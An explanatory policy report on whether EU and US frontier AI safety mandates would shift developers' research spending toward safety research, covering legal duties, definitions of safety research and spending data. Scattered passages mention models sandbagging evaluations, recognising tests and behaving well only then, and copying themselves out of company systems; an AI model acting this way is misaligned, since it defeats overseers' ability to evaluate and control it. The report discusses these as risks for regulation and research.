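# Whether binding AI safety mandates would redirect frontier developers' research spending

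## What the safety rules require of frontier developers

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The European Union and several American states have imposed binding mandates (legal duties backed by penalties) that require them to test their models, reduce the risks and report on both. Whether these mandates also lead the companies to spend more of their money, computing power and staff on safety research depends partly on what the rules require.

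### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer builds a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. It trains the network on enormous quantities of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips. Further training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The company then tests the model and sells access to it through its own app or an interface that other companies' software can call.

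Developers can assign the same chips and staff to capability research or safety research. Capability research aims to make models more capable, faster or cheaper. Safety research produces new knowledge or methods for finding, understanding or reducing the harm a model could do. Much of it falls under evaluation, robustness or interpretability.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do. To find out whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, for example, a developer can give two groups of novices the same laboratory-planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets.

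Robustness researchers try to make safeguards work even when someone is trying to break them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may comply if the user presents the request as part of a story. Researchers collect such tricks, called jailbreaks, and look for training methods and filters that will also stop ones nobody has tried yet.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, while evaluators mostly study its outputs. For example, an interpretability researcher might record the model's internal activity while it answers questions, find a pattern that appears whenever it treats the situation as a test, and then suppress that pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

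All of these can include both research and routine work, evaluation most of all. Developing a better test for biological risk is safety research, while running an existing test on a new model because it is legally required is compliance work. Compliance testing may be valuable, but it produces a result about one model and no new method. A rule that requires "evaluation" could lead to either kind of work.

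### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the current mandates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the regulation dates from July 2024, was amended in 2026 and will take full effect in 2028. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets duties for every company that places such a model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation of the model, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, for regulators who request it. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers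 of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most advanced. A company that knows its own model can do nearly all of this with lawyers, technical writers and some engineering help.

General-purpose models advanced enough to count as systemic-risk models carry additional safety obligations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model on other grounds and move the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

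It is uncertain how many companies the rules will cover. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would carry the extra duties. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules aimed at the frontier. Companies well behind the frontier usually borrow their safety methods from the leaders, so broader rules would cover many firms that are unlikely to develop new ones.

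Article 55 is the core of the regime. In the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer of a systemic-risk model has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
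- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for newly released models. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers: it can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, issue fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use these powers if the dialogues are not enough.

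The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives it misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure it has requested. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Spending on safety research is not a factor, so research reduces a company's legal exposure only to the extent that it helps the company meet its duties.

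### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and "assess and mitigate" could mean very different amounts of effort. The Code of Practice is the EU's attempt to fill in the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

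The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it "does not impose obligations" beyond those already in the Act. A company that declines to sign must still meet every duty in the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

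Signing the Code gives developers a simpler route to compliance. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and it takes their Code commitments into account when setting fines. In the first year, it also treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Article 55 reserves a "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards that may eventually take over the Code's role, so CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, overstated the benefit of signing when it used that term. The Code's own objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

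The Code is the best available guide to what the law demands of everyone, though it is neither law nor a safe harbour. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges the alternative methods of companies that have not signed. A non-signatory whose testing falls far short of the Code would have to explain why.

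### What the Safety and Security chapter obliges a company to do

The chapter consists of ten commitments, with more detailed measures under each, and four appendices. Under Commitment 1, the company writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers how it manages systemic risk across its models. In the Framework, the company sets when it will run quick tests during development, defines tiers of risk, outlines the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. It must finalize the Framework at least two weeks before a release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, reassess it at least once a year, and log every change. This takes up senior people's time, and the forecasting could involve serious analysis. But a company could produce an acceptable Framework without learning anything new about how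 its models work.

For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks (Commitment 2). Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. A developer can study the weapons risk largely by assessing what the model knows and whom it would help, but studying loss of control requires finding out whether the model might deceive its testers, which is much closer to an unsolved research problem.

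#### Risk analysis and evaluation

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The company gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates how likely and severe it would be, and continues monitoring after release. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

The company's evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must all be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, a higher standard than best practice. This standard rises as the field advances, so a company cannot keep using a test just because it was the best available two years ago. It can, however, adopt a test that someone else invented, so the duty does not oblige any particular company to advance safety research.

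Under the quality rules for evaluations in Appendix 3, results must be valid and reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the malicious users they are worried about, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They must also test the company's safeguards by attacking them.

Appendix 3.4 deals with the evaluators themselves. Their teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and the Code gives three alternative indications of this: a PhD or comparable research or engineering experience, a role in creating an established evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The company must provide:

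- adequate access to the model, including where appropriate its activations (the signals passing through the network), its gradients (how the network's results respond to small changes in its parameters) and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as training data and past test results;
- enough time, for which at least 20 business days is suitable in most cases;
- adequate computing budgets, with room for long runs and repeats, as well as adequate staffing and engineering support.

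Appendix 3.4 is the chapter's most promising passage for moving resources, because it entitles people whose job is safety to adequate staff and computing power. But the entitlement is tied to evaluating a particular model, and the appendix doesn't quantify "adequate." A company that moved ten people from its interpretability group to its pre-release testing team would improve its compliance while doing less safety research than before.

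Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires the developer to involve qualified independent evaluators in testing the model and to give them adequate access, time and other resources. The developer is exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, has found nobody suitable. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

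The rules leave most of the details to developers. GovAI found that companies' methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ so much that their results are difficult to compare. A company with an ambitious safety team can use the rules' flexibility to develop better tests, but others can choose whichever acceptable method costs least.

#### The decision to release, and the safeguards

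Commitment 4 requires the company to use the analysis to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for error. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company sets its own criteria for "acceptable" risk. It must define measurable tiers, mostly based on what the model can do, and justify them in its Framework. CSET still sees value in this, because a company that fixes its thresholds in advance cannot quietly relax them as a launch approaches. That protection is limited, since the company can revise its Framework if it logs the change and keeps the document state-of-the-art. Whether a weaker threshold stands therefore depends on whether the AI Office objects. CSET also judged in 2025 that the chapter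 as a whole went far beyond industry practice at the time, when hardly any developer had defined an acceptable level of risk.

Commitment 5 requires the company to implement appropriate safety mitigations that can withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. Its examples range from familiar measures (filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, releasing it in stages) to unsolved research problems, such as developing techniques that would give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. Because these are only examples, a developer can choose the familiar measures, but the robustness requirement could still force it to do research. If jailbreakers keep defeating every known safeguard and the risk is serious, the company has to find something better or keep the model off the market. How much pressure this creates depends on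 how strictly the company has set its own limit on acceptable risk under Commitment 4.

Commitment 6 deals with security, especially theft of the model's parameters. The company chooses a security goal, but here the Code sets a minimum. The goal must cover insider threats and attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, strong encryption and background checks. A developer can substitute others if they achieve the same objectives. Most of this is established security engineering, but part of it overlaps with safety research because the insider threats include AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

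#### Reports and records

A developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model (Commitment 7), though it can get a short extension in some cases. The report contains the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the safeguards. The developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. It must also describe the access and other resources its evaluators received, so the regulator can see some of what goes into testing. The developer does not have to report what it spends on safety research.

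Commitment 9 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harms. Commitment 10 requires developers to keep records, many of them for at least ten years after release, and to publish summaries, but only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit on publication for restricting public scrutiny.

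#### Measure 8.2 and the duty to provide resources

Measure 8.2 of the chapter requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure lists human, financial and computational resources, as well as access to information and knowledge.

The Code requires developers to give resources to the people who hold the four roles described in Measure 8.1: overseeing risk management at board level, "owning" the risks, supporting and monitoring the process, and providing assurance that it works. These are management and control functions, and a safety research group need not have any of them. In the Code's model arrangement, the risk owners are executives who also run core business activities, such as the head of research and the head of product, so a company might even argue that funding a product division's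 risk procedures satisfies the requirement. The resources must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Code does not set a minimum amount, tie the amount to spending on capability research, or require developers to publish a figure.

The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, analyses how companies should interpret Commitment 8, draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers priorities for implementation. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and treats Measure 8.2 in less depth. The guidance would have been a natural place to start making the resource clause central to the regime, if the Commission had wanted to do so.

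#### Research in the recitals

The chapter mentions advancing safety research in a recital, one of the introductory statements that explain a text's purpose and help readers interpret it. Companies' promises are in the commitments that follow. In the recital on innovation, signatories recognise that the chapter should encourage developers to advance the state of the art in AI safety and security, and that an alternative method deserves credit if it is more efficient and its results are equal or better. In another recital, they acknowledge that assessing and mitigating systemic risk merits significant investment of time and resources. These recitals would help a company defend an unconventional method before the AI Office, but they don't give the Office grounds to act against a company that does no original research.

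Nothing in the chapter requires interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. It does include related ideas: evaluators may need access to a model's internal activity, a lack of explainability counts as a possible source of risk, and the examples of emerging safeguards include methods for making a model's written-out reasoning transparent. The rule on deception in Appendix 3 is the most likely source of indirect pressure to do interpretability research. If models become so good at recognising tests that their outward behaviour proves little, state-of-the-art evaluation may come to include looking inside them. Signatories would then have to do the same, but only after someone had made those methods good enough to count as the state of the art.

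### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

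Illinois's SB 315 goes further and takes effect at the same time as New York's law. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. On these accounts, none of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach or an amount that a company must spend. They emphasize public disclosure more than the EU does and prescribe much less about how developers should test. The penalties also differ greatly in size. A fine of $1 million is small for any company with enough revenue to fall under New York's law, while the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover could hurt.

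Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026), describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would directly affect capability research, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months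 to start.

### Four kinds of duty

These rules differ more in what they require a company to do than in the subjects they cover. A documentation duty requires a company to write down, publish or report what it does. A testing duty requires it to carry out or commission evaluations of a model. A performance standard requires it to reach a stated result by any method it chooses. A resource duty requires it to devote staff, money or computing power to a task.

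| Kind of duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Technical documentation and training summary (Article 53); Framework, Model Report, incident reports and records (Commitments 1, 7, 9, 10) | Published frameworks and incident reports in California and New York |
| Testing | Evaluation and adversarial testing (Article 55); risk identification and analysis, external evaluators (Commitments 2 and 3, Appendix 3) | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028; evaluations in the federal bills |
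| Performance | Acceptable risk, robust safeguards, security goal (Commitments 4, 5, 6) | Power to block dangerous models in the federal bills |
| Resource | Measure 8.2; evaluators' staff, time and computing power (Appendix 3.4) | None in the laws and bills above |

Most of the duties concern documentation, including four of the Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments, most of Article 53 and the bulk of the state laws. Testing probably takes up a larger share of a company's budget than the number of testing duties in the table suggests, because one thorough round of evaluations on a frontier model may take more computing power and skilled labour than many reports. The performance duties are less demanding than they appear in the table, because in the EU the developer itself decides what level of risk is acceptable, and only the security duty has an externally set minimum. The only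 specific figure in the resource duties is the suggested 20 business days for an evaluation.

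## What it means for a mandate to redirect research spending

A developer can report higher safety spending after a law takes effect without doing more safety research. The increase may come from legal fees or standard tests, or the company may have relabeled existing projects as safety work. Finding out whether a mandate has redirected research spending therefore requires a definition of safety research and an estimate of what the company would have spent on it without the law.

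### Which work counts as research

Government statisticians have long had to decide which business activities are research. For more than half a century they have had a common manual from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), research and development (R&D) means creative and systematic work that people undertake to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. An activity must meet all five of these criteria:

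- It is novel. A company's project must aim at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying or reverse-engineering a rival's method does not count.
- It is creative, which rules out routine changes to a product.
- It is uncertain. At the outset, nobody can say exactly what the result will be or how much time and money it will take.
- It is systematic: the company plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
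- Other researchers could reproduce or use the results. The company may keep them secret, but it has to write them down. Failed experiments count too.

Of the OECD's criteria for R&D, novelty and uncertainty matter most for AI. The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, "even if undertaken by R&D personnel", along with routine compliance with standards and regulations. It includes work on new or substantially better testing methods. For example, it counts a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug as R&D, but not a blood test at a medical check-up.

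This definition excludes compliance work and safety engineering. A company does compliance work to meet a legal duty or to show that it has met one. Safety engineering applies known methods to make a particular product safer, whether or not a law requires it. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post sceptical of heavy regulation, argues that much AI safety work is ordinary engineering of this kind, such as getting a model to do what the user asks and to stop inventing facts. Developers have to do a lot of this engineering to sell their products. Counting it as safety research would inflate the figure for safety research spending and make any effect of a mandate harder to see.

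### Telling safety research from capability research

The OECD's criteria do not distinguish safety research from capability research. A project to make a model better at chemistry and a project to find out whether it deceives its testers can each be novel and uncertain.

One solution is to classify research by its aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, covers only technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. This includes measuring risks, building safer models, controlling models after release and preparing society for failures. The test is easy to apply, but developers can easily claim that their work meets it.

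Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at effects instead. The title refers to their worry that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using the dimension along which the models differed most. They then checked how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark followed the capability ranking.

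Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Among chat models, scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench, supposedly a measure of alignment, tracked general capability about as well as a capability test would. The researchers concluded that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably separable from general capability.

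These results are a reason to distrust a rising safety score, but they aren't enough to classify an individual project. The correlations compare whole models from 2024 or earlier, and a particular technique could reduce a harm even if the benchmark for that harm also rewards capability. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities and that regulators will struggle to draw the line, partly because the companies know much more about the work. The OECD has a rule for a similar problem in heavy industry. When a company builds an experimental power station that will also sell electricity, only the additional cost of the experimental part counts as R&D. By analogy, if a developer spends $50 million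 training a model it wants to sell and another $5 million studying how the training affects the model's honesty, only the $5 million would count as safety research. The commercial training would still count as capability research even if it made the model safer.

### Five hard cases

This report counts routine testing done to meet a mandate as compliance work, such as running a published set of virology questions on a new model. If the model's score is strange and a team tries to find out why, that investigation can be research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a broader definition, treating risk evaluation, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as a large part of safety research. There is a precedent for this in the OECD's rules, which by convention let statisticians treat the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D, though each trial tests a single product. This report uses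 the narrower definition because under the broader one, any testing duty would increase safety research by definition, and asking whether mandates redirect research would be pointless.

Inventing a test that a model cannot recognise as a test is much more clearly research. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that can spot tests might behave well only during tests. A team that tries to build an undetectable test cannot know whether it will succeed, which makes the work uncertain in the OECD's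 sense.

The benchmark also shows how research turns into routine work. To build it, Li and colleagues had to discover and correct a bias in earlier measurements, where 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the transcript. They released their software so that others could apply it to new models. Developing the tool was safety research, but a company that runs it before every release is doing compliance work or safety engineering.

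To train a model from human feedback, a developer typically asks people which of several answers they prefer and adjusts the model to give more answers like those. Applying an established method is product engineering, while developing a better one is research. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found suggest that this research will often be capability research, because people tend to prefer more capable assistants. It is safety research if it targets a harm that greater capability alone would not remove. A new method to stop models from endorsing a vulnerable user's dangerous beliefs might qualify.

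A classifier that blocks weapons questions is software that sorts users' requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The OECD counts software development as R&D only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance, and it excludes applications built with known methods and existing tools. Training a standard classifier on a list of forbidden topics is therefore safety engineering, while trying to build one that withstands jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet is probably research. The mix of engineering and research depends on the harm. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main barriers for detection tools and classifiers.

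Writing a safety framework is compliance work if a law requires it. The OECD's definition of research excludes legal advice and close support for policy decisions, including decisions about a company's own policies. It includes research that gives decision-makers thorough knowledge of a matter they have to decide. If a developer wants to set a risk threshold and no existing study shows how much a model helps a novice build a weapon, an original experiment on that question is safety research, but the pages of the framework that report the result are not.

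### Redirection and how to measure it

Redirection is a rise in the share of research resources going to safety research that would not have happened without the mandate. It compares the company under the law with the same company in the same year without the law:

Redirection = S₁/R₁ − S₀/R₀

Here S is spending on safety research, R is spending on all research, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the mandate. The result is negative if the mandate lowers safety's share of research spending. Nobody can observe what the same company would have spent without the mandate, so every figure for redirection is an estimate.

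Developers can also respond to a mandate in two other ways that can be mistaken for redirection. They can fund compliance work with resources that would have gone to safety research (displacement), or count existing work as safety research without changing it (relabelling).

A developer can spend more on safety research without giving it a larger share of the research budget. If the budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and safety research doubles from $500 million to $1 billion, the safety share is still 5%. The same applies to computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share gives safety researchers twice as much after six months, even though the developer's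 priorities have not changed.

Safety's share of research spending can also rise while the amount spent on safety stays the same. If a mandate led the developer to cut capability research by $2 billion and leave safety research at $500 million, the safety share would rise from 5% to 6.25%. This counts as redirection, even though it funds no additional safety research. It is therefore best to look at both the share and the dollar amount.

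### The same $100 million, spent five ways

A hypothetical developer would spend $10 billion on research without a mandate, including $500 million on safety research. A mandate costs it $100 million. The example assumes that nothing else changes and that the developer's published safety figure includes everything it labels as safety, including compliance work and outside testing. In the relabelling case, the developer covers the $100 million by reclassifying existing capability work as safety work.

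| What happens to the $100 million | Safety research | All research | True share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money funds safety research | $600m | $10.1bn | 5.94% | 5.94% |
| Capability research gives up money to safety research | $600m | $10.0bn | 6.00% | 6.00% |
| The safety budget pays for compliance work | $400m | $9.9bn | 4.04% | 5.00% |
| The company relabels capability work as safety research | $500m | $10.0bn | 5.00% | 6.00% |
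| New money pays outside testers to run standard tests | $500m | $10.0bn | 5.00% | 5.94% |

Only the first two rows are redirection. The share rises slightly less with new money because the research budget also grows. New money and a transfer from capability research give safety researchers the same $100 million, but only the transfer slows capability research. In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models. The model also illustrates that "new" resources have to come from somewhere. If all of a developer's chips are in use, giving safety more computing power leaves less for customers until the company can get more chips.

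Compliance work is not research, so paying for it from the safety budget cuts both safety research and total research by $100 million. The true safety share drops by almost a percentage point, but outsiders would not see this displacement because the published figure stays at 5%.

Some other cases in the table also look identical in the published figures. Relabelling produces the same 6% as a real transfer from capability research, and paying outside testers produces the same 5.94% as new money for safety research.

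The effect of paying outside testers depends on where their fee comes from and how they spend it. If the fee came out of the safety budget, the true share would fall to 4.04%, as it does with in-house compliance work. If the fee were newly funded and the testers spent $20 million of it on inventing better tests, the developer would finance $520 million of safety research out of a total of $10.02 billion, or 5.19%.

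The direct cost of a mandate may also understate its effect on research. The post on Strange Loop Canon argues that compliance slows the rest of an organisation, and that Facebook's legal department, about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, strains the business far more than its 2.5% share of staff would suggest. The post does not measure that strain, but if safety researchers had to spend weeks waiting for approvals, the mandate would displace some research that its direct cost would not include.

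### What evidence would tell them apart

The best evidence would be a list of a developer's research projects, sorted by a definition fixed before the mandate. The OECD suggests asking what a project's objectives are, what is new about it, what methods and staff it uses, and how widely its results apply. A relabelled project would have a new name but the same objectives and staff as the year before.

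Displacement would show up in staff time and computing logs, for example if interpretability researchers began spending their weeks preparing test results for regulators. Contracts would show whether outside testers were running standard tests or developing new ones. An auditor could tell new money from money taken out of capability research by comparing the chips and staff that capability teams received with what the company had planned to give them before the mandate.

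Some of these records may not exist. Gan points out that Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's estimate of how much research computing went to safety relies on best-effort labels from a single week. The EU's Code does not require developers to report their spending on safety research.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring publication instead of sorting projects by purpose. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capability research toward this share would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The group acknowledges that companies might keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid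 leaking it, which could make the experiments less relevant.

Even perfect accounts would not show what the company would have spent on safety without the law. Suppose the true safety share rises from 5% to 7% in the year after a mandate. If the company would have gone to 6.5% anyway because its latest models were harder to control, the mandate has redirected only half a percentage point. A mandate could also redirect spending while the share stays at 5%, if competition would otherwise have pushed it down to 4%. The right baseline date is also unclear, because companies could have adjusted to the EU's rules when the Code came out, when the duties took effect or when enforcement began, or earlier in anticipation.

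A comparison group would help estimate a mandate's effect. If the safety share of research spending rose by 2 percentage points at developers the mandate covers and by 1.5 points at similar developers it doesn't, the estimated effect would be half a point, provided both groups' shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Such a group is hard to find at the frontier because the EU's rules also cover foreign developers that sell in the EU. Smaller developers below the threshold are a poor match, and the mandate may affect them too because they borrow methods from the leaders.

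Internal documents may be more informative than spending trends. If a company rejected a proposal for a new evaluation research team and later approved it because its lawyers said existing tests would no longer satisfy the regulator, that would be good evidence that the mandate redirected spending. Rapid hiring of evaluation researchers that began a year before anyone proposed the law would be evidence against this.

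### Whether more spending is the right measure

Developers can sometimes reduce harm without doing more safety research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. A mandate that made every developer install known safeguards could prevent a great deal of harm without redirecting any research. If developers paid for the installation from their safety budgets, the mandate would count as displacement. Users might then be safer this year, but with slower progress on unsolved problems.

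Research spending matters because some safety tests are not yet reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Requiring developers to buy more of the same tests would not have helped much, because someone first had to find a better way to test.

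Spending is still only an input, and an expensive project can fail. Gan suggests measuring how quickly particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard, which is closer to what matters than dollars or the number of papers. But this requires credible estimates of the hazard before and after the work, and for loss of control such estimates are largely judgment. Where good safeguards already exist, counting how many developers use them and how many incidents still occur is more useful. Developers have far fewer safeguards to adopt for models that recognise when they are being tested, so the amount of research on that problem is a better guide to whether a mandate is helping.

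## What developers spend on safety research now

The most direct public measurement of a frontier developer's safety effort is in Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Public figures for money and staff are much rougher, and the share of a company's published papers that are about safety depends heavily on what it keeps secret.

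### Money

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company must file before it offers shares to the American public. It added its third-quarter results a week later. Until then, outsiders knew the company's finances mainly from press reports.

According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than drug companies such as Merck and Pfizer put into their ongoing research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a market research firm, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. The $18.8 billion includes the cost of serving customers.

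Neither figure separates safety research from other work. Sacra covers the filing's computing costs, donations and financing charges but gives no amount for safety. Companies' accounts usually group costs by function, such as research or sales, so the salaries of safety and capability researchers appear on the same line. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of AI, but that commitment has no specified budget.

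A company may also play down its safety spending in a prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

Cost breakdowns for other developers also don't show safety spending separately. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed financial documents when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combined these with press reports about Anthropic and sorted each company's costs into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. Research computing made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. Staff accounted for 15% at MiniMax and 23%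 at Z.ai.

Even if a company published a safety budget, changes in the price of computing power could distort it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion for computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A safety team that ran its experiments on short-term capacity would show a larger budget for the same research.

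Most of the safety-related funding that companies announce is for outsiders. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI pointed to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". The Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year of March 2026. AI resilience includes foundational safety research, independent testing and industry standards, and OpenAI did not say how much would go to each. OpenAI also mentioned a $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health. None of these figures shows what OpenAI spends on its own safety researchers.

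### Computing power

Developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models that the companies never released and other research.

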